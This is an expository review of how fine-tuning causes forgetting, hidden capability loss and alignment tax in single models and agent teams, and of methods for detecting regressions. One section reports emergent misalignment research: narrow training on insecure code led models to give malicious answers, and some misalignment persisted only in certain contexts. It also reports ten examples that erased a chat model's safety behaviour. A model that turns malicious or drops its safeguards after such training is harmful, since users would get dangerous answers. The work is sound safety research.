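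| Training task and method | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, imitating its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| General knowledge, imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, reinforcement learning | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The arithmetic model moved farthest by this measure and lost almost nothing. But the overall correlation is weak largely because it pools the training tasks. The correlations for the separate tasks, calculated from the published results, are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, although each comes from only six results. Even within a task, the divergence mostly separates reinforcement learning from imitation. It doesn't reliably rank the two kinds of imitation, as the first two rows show. A developer can use it to compare updates on the same task, but a limit that is safe for one task may not suit another.

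Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses fresh data from the model being trained. Imitation also caused much less forgetting when they generated new examples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually made little difference.

Their simulations suggest that the advantage has limits, because reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports the general explanation with a proof that, in a simplified model, reinforcement learning keeps the right amount of probability on old behaviour. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the link between KL divergence and forgetting, and derives that a poorly matched teacher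 causes extra forgetting even when a model learns from its own outputs.

### Abilities that are hidden but not erased

A low score after training doesn't prove that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented biographies, so they knew which facts a model had seen. They first trained a model on statements about 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

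Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 steps of new training. To test whether the facts remained, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on half of the old questions, in a single pass, and tested it on the other half. The two halves covered different people, so the retraining couldn't have taught the model the test answers. Retraining restored accuracy to nearly 100% when done after the first 150 steps, and to 96% when done at the end. They conclude that the model had mostly lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task.

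That recovery used a lot of old data, but a second experiment restored safety with very little. Ten examples that taught a Llama 2 chat model to present itself as completely obedient lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusing harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%. The model went through each set ten times.

In the biography experiment, freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while elastic weight consolidation reached at most 13%. Storing and replaying 20% of the old data reached 77%. Freezing can also hurt performance when a model has to learn new facts. When a Llama 3 model had to learn a series of factual corrections, freezing six layers lowered the success rate from 62% to 51%.

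*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how new training can hide old facts. Suppose a model has learned that Ann lives in Paris, and gives Paris a score of 5 and Osaka a score of 3 when asked where she lives. It is then trained on many new people, all of whom live in Japan. Early in this training, the score of every Japanese city rises by 3, whoever the question is about. Osaka now scores 6 for Ann, so the model gives the wrong answer, though Paris still scores higher than every other city outside Japan. Subtracting the common increase would restore the right answer.

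For each old fact a, they split the change in the model's scores z after t training steps into two parts:

$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t)$$

The common shift c(t) is the average change over old facts of the same kind, and v_a(t) is the change specific to one fact. In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly declined. Subtracting c(t) left only the slow decline. The common shift had made the facts harder to recall without erasing them, while the specific changes gradually erased them.

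The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model with a billion parameters. They removed the direction of largest change from each matrix of weight changes. This restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. But once the model had partly learned those facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model had when it recalled the new ones equally well.

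Waiting for old facts to return was less reliable. They returned when the new facts were arbitrary, such as a random employer for an invented person, but not when the new facts followed a pattern, such as car models whose manufacturers were carmakers. Palit and colleagues think the common shift remained useful for predicting the patterned facts, so training didn't undo it. They tested only one existing model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways.

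Some losses in team experiments may be hidden in the same way. When Nekoei and colleagues briefly retrained their Hanabi agent with its earlier partners, it recovered about a quarter of what it had lost. More retraining might have recovered the rest, so the other three quarters were not necessarily erased.

### How researchers measure and reduce the alignment tax

Askell and colleagues discussed the alignment tax of training on human preferences in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Ouyang and colleagues made the tax widely known in 2022, when they found that training InstructGPT to follow instructions made it worse at some standard language tasks.

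In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measure the tax with the formula for F above, using five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, following instructions, reasoning, programming and mathematics. They train models on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one they rejected, and measure success by how often the model gives the preferred response the higher probability.

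BALIGN selects the response pairs that seem least likely to cause damage. It avoids pairs where the original model already strongly favours one response, pairs where one response is much longer, and pairs that share a lot of vocabulary with general-capability data. The table shows the results of training models to avoid harmful responses.

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B, general loss (points) | Llama 3.1 8B, preference gain (points) | Qwen2.5 7B, general loss (points) |
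|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| 5% selected by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, most of the reduction in the alignment tax came from using less data. Training on a random 5% of the data reduced the tax by 4.34 points, and BALIGN's selection reduced it by only another 0.15. The selection mattered more for how well Llama learned the preferences. For Qwen, the selection also made a clear difference to the tax.

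The choice of data can matter even when the amount stays the same. Kim and colleagues divided the pairs into five equal groups by how strongly the original model favoured one response, giving more weight to a preference for the chosen response. Training on the lowest group reduced Llama's general capability by 0.08 points, while training on the highest reduced it by 3.48. The groups with the most and least shared vocabulary caused similar losses, although under Kim and colleagues' theory, overlap should increase interference. Overlap mainly reduced how much the model learned from the pairs.

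Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, use "alignment tax" more broadly, for general abilities lost when a model trains on a specialised subject. Their method leaves the original model frozen and trains a second model, called the memory, on the subject. A small router decides how much each model contributes to the next token:

$$p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{original}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

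The router chooses a λ between 0 and 1 for each token. The researchers trained the system on biology tasks, many of which involve DNA or protein sequences, and measured general ability on five other benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the biology score, followed by the change in the average score on those five benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
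| Full fine-tuning | 37.3 / −13.5 | 41.2 / −31.4 | 43.8 / −25.6 |
| Low-rank adapter | 32.1 / −17.1 | 32.1 / −9.6 | 41.4 / −3.7 |
| MemSFT | 42.8 / +0.6 | 42.9 / +0.4 | 42.8 / −0.1 |

The adapter trained far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but it did more damage to the 8B model and to the 14B model trained on law. The damage also varied widely between skills, which the averages don't show. After full fine-tuning on biology, the 14B model's score for following instructions fell from 85.7 to 18.9, while its score on a multilingual knowledge test fell by only 4.2 points. An agent could lose its team's message format this way while keeping all the knowledge it needs for the task.

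MemSFT preserved general ability, but it requires running a second model, the memory, with 8 billion parameters. Freezing the original model was not enough by itself. When the memory contributed a fixed 70% to every token, the 14B system's general average fell from 83.2 to 44.3 because the memory had too much influence on the system's answers. In this respect, the system resembles a team more than a single model.

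### Broad changes after narrow training

Narrow training can also change how a model chooses to act without removing an ability. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so training on code was not enough to cause it.

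The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also produced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They found that some internal features became more active after the training, including one that was usually active in text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed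 such answers.

They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and that making a malicious character more active helps the model produce insecure code but also affects its answers on other subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports related evidence of overlap. Fine-tuning changed the model's activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated ones.

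The change was easy to reverse in the OpenAI experiments. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an almost immediate recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in response length between the datasets. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide the problem, leaving a model misaligned only in certain contexts, such as prompts that resemble the code it trained on.

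The effect is also less general than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on both secure and insecure code and compared the results, so that damage from fine-tuning in general would cancel out. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned with both random seeds. The effect usually appeared after the models had learned most of the task, so stopping at the last checkpoint before it appeared preserved 93% of the coding skill on average. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. The two open models among them had 235 and 397 billion parameters, which fits with larger models being more susceptible.

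Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 datasets for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently. They also warn that common tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability. In a team, a checker that approves bad work on purpose would need a different fix from one that no longer recognises it.

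### Where the comparison with teams holds and where it fails

The following table compares the damage from fine-tuning in single models and in teams. It combines results from separate studies because no experiment described so far fine-tunes one agent and measures the damage to both its solo performance and its team's performance.

| | Single model | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shifts | Tend to cause more forgetting, mainly when comparing updates on the same task | Tend to cause more damage, but a small change to a convention can also be serious |
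| Shared weights | Let training on one skill affect another | Let training on one role affect another |
| Separate weights | Protect an old skill if the new weights stay out of use during the old task | Prevent one agent's training from overwriting another, but not changes in the messages it receives |
| Unchanged weights | The model behaves as before on the same input | The agent may perform worse because its inputs or their meaning have changed |
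| Recovery | Brief retraining can restore hidden abilities | Putting back the old partner may restore an unchanged agent's performance |
| Tests of each model alone | Reveal losses if they cover the right skills | Can miss losses that appear only when the agents work together |

The comparison works best for a team with a shared policy, because the planner and the worker are then two skills of one network and results on forgetting apply almost directly to both. Learning from the model's own outputs, using less data and stopping early could help protect the untrained role. These methods could also help with separate policies, since a planner that stays close to its old behaviour is less likely to act in ways its teammates have not adapted to. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their team did much better with a limit on each update than without one.

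But the KL divergence measures how much an agent changed, not how much its teammates depend on what changed. Suppose a planner has always used priority 1 for the most urgent job, and after an update it uses 1 for the least urgent job half the time. If nothing else changes, the divergence from old to new is log 2, or about 0.69. A worker that still reads 1 as urgent would do half its jobs in the wrong order. Completely rewording the plans could produce a far larger divergence and do no harm, if the worker understands both versions.

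Calling the loss "forgetting" can also lead a developer to fix the wrong agent. The worker that received more long plans had forgotten nothing, so retraining it on its old short plans would not help. The developer would have to make the planner write shorter plans again or teach the worker to follow long ones. Even editing an agent's text instructions can cause losses like this, because it changes what the agent writes to its teammates.

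For the same reason, the alignment tax of each model doesn't add up to a tax for the team. A closer equivalent for a team is the drop in its return when the new planner A′ replaces A and the worker B stays the same:

$$F_{\text{team}}=J(A,B)-J(A',B)$$

In the earlier example with expert graders, F_team was 12 points, although testing the two agents on saved inputs would have shown no loss.

Recovery also works differently. Restoring a single model's old weights brings back its old abilities but removes whatever the update taught it. In a team, restoring the old planner can bring back the worker's performance without changing the worker, as long as the worker hasn't adapted to the new planner. In the scheduling example, after A's update, B learned to subtract 2 minutes from A's guesses. If the developer then restored the old A, which guesses 10 minutes too high, every job would get 8 minutes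 more than it needs.

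## How to detect and measure collateral damage

F_team is an average over tasks, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. A developer can look for those losses in five steps:

1. Save the old team and measure it before the update.
2. List the abilities the update should improve and the ones it should leave alone.
3. Run the old and new teams on the same tasks under the same conditions.
4. Count lost tasks and gained tasks separately for each ability.
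5. Swap old and new agents to find which pairing causes the losses, then look for the step that fails.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but mostly by editing an agent's instructions or simulating faults. Few of the tests involved changing weights.

### What to record before the update

The saved team should include the weights, instructions, message formats and tool versions, so the old agents can still run. The developer also needs a record of which agent did each part of the work, to compare roles and workloads.

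Developers should run the old team at least twice on the same tasks to see how much its results vary by chance. If the team has a 50% chance of completing each of 40 tasks, two runs will differ on about 20 of them, with about ten apparent gains and ten apparent losses. Ten losses after an update would therefore not be enough to show that the update caused harm.

It is best to fix the list of abilities before seeing any results. *SkillFocus* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract recurring requirements from task descriptions, such as writing a formula into specified spreadsheet cells. Three independent attempts grouped the tasks in similar ways, with agreement between 0.88 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On three of four benchmarks, at least 86% of tasks had several requirements, so a task outside the target group can still share some of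 that group's requirements. A list for a team should also cover abilities that belong to no single agent, such as catching each other's mistakes.

Rarely used abilities need their own tests. If refunds make up 1% of requests, 500 randomly chosen tasks will include about five. If an update makes the team mishandle a fifth of refunds, the team would still get all five right about a third of the time. With 30 refund tasks, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 1 in 800.

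Testing more abilities produces more false alarms. If an update affects none of 20 abilities and the developer tests each at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. A surprising loss is therefore a reason to retest that ability on new tasks.

### Counting lost tasks separately

Suppose an update gains 12 tasks out of 100 and loses 8. The average shows an improvement of 4 points, the same as for an update that gains 4 tasks and loses none. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure the losses with the negative flip rate:

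$$\text{negative flip rate}=\frac{\text{tasks lost}}{\text{tasks the old version got right}}$$

If the old team completed 60 of the 100 tasks, the rate is 8/60, or about 13%. Bansal and colleagues' compatibility score is 1 minus this rate.

Running both teams on the same tasks also makes the average change more precise, because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. With G tasks gained and L lost out of n, the standard error of the change is

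$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{G+L-\frac{(G-L)^2}{n}}$$

If two teams each attempt a different set of 500 tasks and complete about 80% of them, the standard error of the difference between their completion rates is about 2.5 percentage points. If both teams attempt the same 500 tasks and their outcomes differ on 8% of them, the standard error is about 1.3 points. A comparison using different tasks would need four times as many tasks per team to be equally precise.

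The exact McNemar test uses only the tasks whose outcomes changed. If the update made no overall difference, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would then occur about half the time, so the 4-point improvement could easily be chance. But the test only measures whether gains and losses balance. A team that could no longer solve 40 tasks but could now solve 40 others would show no significant change. To find out whether particular losses are real, the developer has to run each task several times with both teams.

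Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, counted gains and losses when language-model agents received written skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. They tested three combinations of model and agent software on 94 questions about financial documents and 392 spreadsheet tasks. Each combination ran without skills and with three sets of skills written in different ways. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the financial questions, the set that gained the most tasks had the smallest net benefit:

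| How the skills were written | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following Anthropic's guide | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Tank and Nama's own method | 11 | 4 | +7 |
| Following OpenAI's guide | 12 | 7 | +5 |

Across all 18 comparisons, the agents gained 553 tasks and lost 324, so losses cancelled 59% of the gains. Every set of skills lost at least two tasks. But each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so an unknown share of both totals is ordinary variation between runs. Only three of the 18 net changes remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, all of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets.

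Tank and Nama traced 14 of the 81 losses on financial questions to skills the agent never opened. The agent could still see the skills' short descriptions, and in one case it gave the same wrong answer with all three sets of skills. In a team that shares one transcript, an instruction added for one agent might affect the others in the same way.

Some apparent losses occurred because the grader could not evaluate certain modern spreadsheet functions and marked correct formulas as wrong. When Tank and Nama recalculated 663 failed answers that contained formulas, 226 were correct. An update that only changes the style of an agent's output can therefore look as if it removed a skill. Developers should read a sample of the lost tasks before trying to repair anything.

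Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, used automated methods to rewrite the instructions and software around a frozen GPT-5.4 model. To account for variation between runs, they ran each task eight times and counted it as covered if the agent succeeded at least once. All 16 modified agents covered some new tasks and lost others. One agent's average success rate on 97 banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, but it lost ten tasks the original agent had covered.

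Even with eight attempts per task, results can differ by chance. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving a task at least once in eight attempts, so about half the time, exactly one of two sets of attempts by the same agent would include a success. A fall from eight successes to none is convincing evidence of a loss, but a fall from one to none is not.

These studies of skills and agent software left the model's weights unchanged. Sheng and Lu compared successive releases of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose weights did differ. On one programming benchmark, the older models each solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. These updates were much broader than a targeted one, and the models worked without teammates.

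Sheng and Lu also looked for signals to predict which answers would become wrong. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how far the output had shifted, including KL divergence, more often added useful information on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every update, and combining them rarely helped. A developer could use such signals to choose tasks for closer testing, but would still need to run the tasks.

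### Checking abilities outside the target

A fixed list of abilities lets evaluators compare an update's effect on its target with its effect on everything else. Wang and colleagues made this comparison in the SkillFocus experiments for edits to an agent's written skill, with the model frozen. The table shows one edit on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Target tasks | Change on target (points) | Other tasks | Change on others (points) |
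|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, trivia questions | 93 | +1.1 | 107 | 0.0 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 89 | +46.1 | 31 | +16.1 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 31 | +6.5 | 22 | +4.5 |
| IFBench, formatting instructions | 3 | 0.0 | 86 | +8.1 |

The IFBench edit was meant to make the agent end sentences with an emoji when asked. It had no net effect on the three tasks that required this, and all the improvement came from other tasks. An edit's purpose can therefore be a poor predictor of which tasks it will affect.

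None of the four edits lowered the average on other tasks, but an average can hide losses within a group. The spreadsheet edit fixed seven of the 31 other tasks and broke two. SkillFocus accepts an edit if the net change is positive on each of two sets of tasks, so it would also accept one that fixed 12 tasks and broke 8 in each set.

A stricter rule would also limit the number of lost tasks for each ability. But *Beneath the Surface* found that stricter acceptance rules can discard useful versions of an agent. Any limit on losses will also sometimes reject a good update by chance. It makes sense to set tight limits for abilities where a failure has serious consequences, and to repeat the test before rejecting an update over one or two tasks.

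### Version-swap tests

Once a team has lost tasks, the developer has to find out which change is responsible. Suppose agents A and B have both received updates, and the developer tests all four pairings on the same tasks:

| Success rate (%) | Old B | New B |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 80 | 81 |
| New A | 72 | 86 |

The new A lowers the score by 8 points with the old B and raises it by 5 with the new B. The interaction measures how much the effect of one update depends on the other:

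$$I=J(A',B')-J(A',B)-J(A,B')+J(A,B)=86-72-81+80=+13$$

If the two updates acted independently, the new pair would score 80 − 8 + 1 = 73. It scores 13 points more, so the new A works well with a suitable partner and the 8-point loss comes from its poor fit with the old B. If the new pair had scored 73, the new A would have lowered the score by 8 points with either partner. In that case, the developer should look for a skill that A has lost or information that it no longer passes on.

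If the developer has updated only A, there is no new B to test, but they can create one by training a copy of B with the new A. This is useful even if the team will keep the old B, because it shows whether retraining B would solve the problem. It also tests dependence between agents more directly than Yoon and Kim's compensator rate does.

The guarantee of improvement that Xie and colleagues proved does not cover a swap, so the developer has to measure the swap's effect. The four pairings have to differ only in the agents, so they all need the same standing instructions and message formats. Each pairing should also start with no earlier conversations, or with the same ones, to avoid the effect of inherited history that Choi and colleagues found.

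Estimating an interaction takes more data than a simple comparison because it combines four measurements. If each pairing in the example were tested on its own set of 500 tasks, the standard error would be about 3.6 points, and +13 would be clear evidence of an interaction. With 100 tasks per pairing, the standard error would be about 8 points, and +13 could be chance. Using the same tasks for all four pairings usually reduces the error.

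The swap test can't show why the new A fits badly with the old B, but the developer can look for the cause by sorting B's inputs into kinds, such as short and long plans. If B succeeds as often as before on each kind but receives more long plans, the cause is a shift in occupancy. If B does worse on plans that look familiar, their meaning may have changed, as in the scheduling example.

### Testing larger teams

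If each agent has two versions, a team of n agents has 2ⁿ combinations, so a team of three has 8 and a team of six has 64. Testing all 64 on 500 tasks takes 32,000 runs before any repeats. A developer can learn much of the same information from a well-chosen sample of those runs.

| Plan for six agents | Combinations | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each agent alone in the old team, and restore each alone in the new team | 14 | Each update's effect among old teammates and among new ones |
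| Replace each agent and each pair in the old team | 22 | Every interaction between two updates, with the other agents old |
| Test the combinations with an even number of new agents | 32 | Average effects and two-way interactions, if interactions among four or more agents are negligible |
| Test everything | 64 | All effects and interactions |

A developer can start by testing the updated agent with both its old teammates and new ones. If the update improves results with new teammates but worsens them with old ones, the developer can then test pairs that include the updated agent. Changing agents only within the old team would not reveal this difference.

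Interactions can matter for particular combinations even when they are small overall. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested a document-search system with five ways of preparing a query and four options for a later control step. The overall interaction was small, but some combinations scored up to about 5 points higher or lower than expected from the separate effects.

The order in which agents act can reduce the number of runs needed to test a team. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a team that proposes research hypotheses in Earth observation. One agent filters ideas, another writes hypotheses and a third judges them. The researchers tested all eight ways of assigning GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to these roles. Because the judge acts last, both models could judge the same hypotheses, so the researchers needed only four sets. This doesn't work if the judge can send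 work back. Changing the judge also changes the scores, so a team with an updated checker needs an outside grader.

*CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) provides software for running and analysing such tests. Its statistical model accounts for differences in task difficulty. The researchers checked the software on a question-answering system with 18 combinations and 50 questions, and included a component that did nothing. The software correctly detected no effect from that component (p = 0.68), and found that the choice of model mattered most when the system retrieved no documents. A developer can run a similar check on a team by replacing one agent with an identical copy, which should have no effect.

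When developers update several agents in turn, they can also compare the gains estimated from old rollouts with those estimated from fresh ones. A gap between the two can reveal trouble before they run a full swap test.

### Finding the step that fails

A failed task may contain several bad steps, and the earlier ones often cause the later ones. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) traces these links with a graph in which each step points to the steps that use its output. A judge model scores every step from 1 to 5, taking into account the information the step received. If a failing step depends on another failing step, AgentEval attributes the failure to the earlier one. Otherwise, it marks the failing step as a root cause.

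AgentEval was tested on customer service, data analysis and document processing. Human experts had identified 195 failing steps in 150 runs, and AgentEval found 89% of them. The same judge found 67% without the graph, and a judge given only the final output found 41%. AgentEval identified the root cause correctly 72% of the time. Human annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then simulated six kinds of model update in each of the three workflows. AgentEval detected 94% of the regressions, and 88% of its alerts were correct. They tested only 18 combinations of update and workflow, so a few more mistakes could change these figures considerably. The results were much less clear in a four-month trial, in which 18 engineers judged 8 of 23 alerts genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false.

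One change in the trial raised the document-processing agent's average score by 2 points but lowered its score on long documents by 11. If long documents made up 10% of the tasks, scores on the other tasks would have risen by about 3.4 points. The loss showed up only in a separate set of unusual cases. The changes were mainly to prompts and data formats, although one regression followed an update by the model's provider. Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune any agents to test the system.

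AgentEval also works less well when agents loop or hand over work without recording what depends on what. Guo and colleagues estimate that 40–60% of runs in multi-agent teams have such patterns, and their simulations suggest that the graph adds little when the share exceeds about 60%.

The step that fails may also belong to an agent that nobody changed. In the scheduling example, a judge would see good estimates from A and a bad schedule from B, so it would probably mark B's step as the root cause. The failure does appear at that step, but a version-swap test would show that it began with A's update.

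Developers can also look for the cause by replacing one agent's output with correct answers, as Yoon and Kim did. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) applies this test to parts of an investment system and explains how to interpret the results. If the score recovers, the replaced part was lowering it. If it doesn't, that part may still be at fault, because a later part may not be using its input. Some repairs work only together, so replacing one part at a time can miss them.

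### Measuring roles and load

Let w_i be agent i's share of the work in a team of n agents. Normalised entropy measures how evenly they share it:

$$E=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\log w_i$$

E is 1 when all the shares are equal and 0 when one agent does everything. If the shares of three agents change from 50, 30 and 20% to 80, 15 and 5%, E falls from 0.94 to 0.56. It stays at 0.94 if the first and third agents exchange shares, so the developer should also measure how much of the work has moved:

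$$M=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|w_i^{\text{new}}-w_i^{\text{old}}\right|$$

M is 30% in both cases. The share of work can also differ depending on whether work is measured in tokens, tool calls or time, so the developer should choose a measure before the update and use the same one afterward.

Neither index shows whether agents have distinct roles. For that, the developer can list the jobs in each run, such as loading the pot or serving soup, and record who did each one. Let K be the job and A the agent that did it. Role separation is then

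$$R=1-\frac{H(K\mid A)}{H(K)}$$

H(K) is the uncertainty about which job someone is doing, and H(K | A) is what remains after learning who is doing it. R is 1 if knowing the agent always reveals the job and 0 if it reveals nothing. Suppose half of the jobs in a kitchen are loading and half are serving:

| Division of work | Load evenness E | Role separation R |
|---|---|---|
| One cook loads and the other serves | 1 | 1 |
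| Each cook does half of both jobs | 1 | 0 |
| One cook does everything | 0 | 0 |

The two indices therefore distinguish the two forms of role collapse. Because R counts completed jobs, it can detect distinct roles that MEAL's heterogeneity index might miss. But R stays at 1 if the cooks swap jobs, so the developer should also compare the full record of who did what.

A low E or R can be normal. The usual split of costs between Jiang and colleagues' planners and executors gives an E of only about 0.59, and voters who answer the same question are supposed to have an R near 0. A change in either index is worth investigating, but it counts as damage only if results get worse, such as through missed deadlines, higher costs or failures on tasks that need the idle agent. Those failures may not show in the overall success rate, as in the earlier example where B learned to idle.

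The most direct way to check an agent's contribution is to remove its messages and rerun the tasks. If the score on one kind of task stays the same, the team doesn't currently need the agent for that kind of task. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' measure of causal influence, this test measures usefulness.

### Correct answers from poorly coordinated teams

A team can give correct answers even when its agents ignore their roles or each other, because one capable model may solve the task alone. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) calls this illusory coordination. The researchers used automatic methods to choose the roles and connections of language-model teams for one subject, then tested the teams on five other subjects. They did not change the model's weights.

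They measure role alignment by converting texts into vectors and comparing their directions. For agent i, with role description p_i and output y_i, it is

$$\mathcal R_i=\cos(p_i,y_i)\times\big(1-\text{average similarity of }y_i\text{ to the other agents' outputs}\big)$$

A high value means the agent's output resembles its role description and differs from what its teammates wrote. A second measure, connection significance, combines how closely an agent's output resembles the messages it received with a judge model's assessment of whether those messages were useful.

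One team designed for legal questions scored 41.8% on science questions, compared with 38.9% for a team designed for science. But the legal team's role alignment on science questions was only 22% of its value on legal questions. Across six benchmarks, the correlation between role alignment and accuracy ranged from −0.10 to 0.11, and connection significance was almost as weakly related to accuracy.

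These results show that accuracy and the two measures can diverge, but they don't prove that coordination broke down. A description of a legal expert will have little in common with a physics answer, so role alignment could fall even if the agents divided the work well. Nearly every team also had its lowest role alignment on the same benchmark, which requires combining several long documents, so the measure seems to depend partly on the type of task.

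So and colleagues also tried swapping parts of the teams. Using roles designed for another subject lowered accuracy by 13.0 points on average, while using another subject's connections lowered it by 1.2 points. Roles clearly mattered, even though the role alignment index hardly predicted which answers would be correct, so the swap gave clearer evidence of damage than the index did. Role alignment may still be useful for comparing the same team on the same tasks before and after an update, but the study didn't test this.

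### Checking an upgrade before release

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a series of checks on upgrades to a simulated robot arm. The first checks compare the new version with the old one to see whether other software can still call it, whether it stays within its permissions, whether it behaves similarly and whether the system can still recover from its failures. The new version then runs in an isolated test environment, and finally in shadow mode, where it receives the same inputs as the old version but doesn't control the robot.

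In a test with 18 harmless upgrades and 24 deliberately faulty ones, the first checks stopped 18 of the faulty upgrades and none of the harmless ones. The other six had problems too slight to cross the thresholds. Forty percent of the problems that the next two stages detected appeared only in shadow mode.

The checks also appeared to remove most of the improvement from upgrading. After six rounds of upgrades, a robot that installed every new version succeeded on 72.9% of tasks, compared with 67.4% for one that used the checks and 65.5% for one that never upgraded. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The robot without checks had installed unsafe versions by the final round in 60% of the repeated experiments, while the one with checks never had. The experiment used a single robot and faults the researchers had designed, so these rates may not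 apply to fine-tuned teams.

In shadow mode, the new agent's messages never reach its teammates, so the test can show that its output has changed but not how the others will respond. To find out how they respond, a developer can first rerun saved tasks with the complete new team, then give that team a small share of real tasks.

Qin and colleagues also tested rollback, which restores the old version after a problem appears. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts when they disturbed the robot's sensors, movements or surroundings. In a team, restoring only one agent mixes old and new versions. In the version-swap example, the new pair scores 86%. Restoring only A would give 81%, but restoring only B would give 72%, which is worse than restoring both. The swap table shows which agents the developer can safely restore alone. Restoring an agent's weights also leaves the new version's messages in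 the team's history, so the developer should restore or clear that history too.
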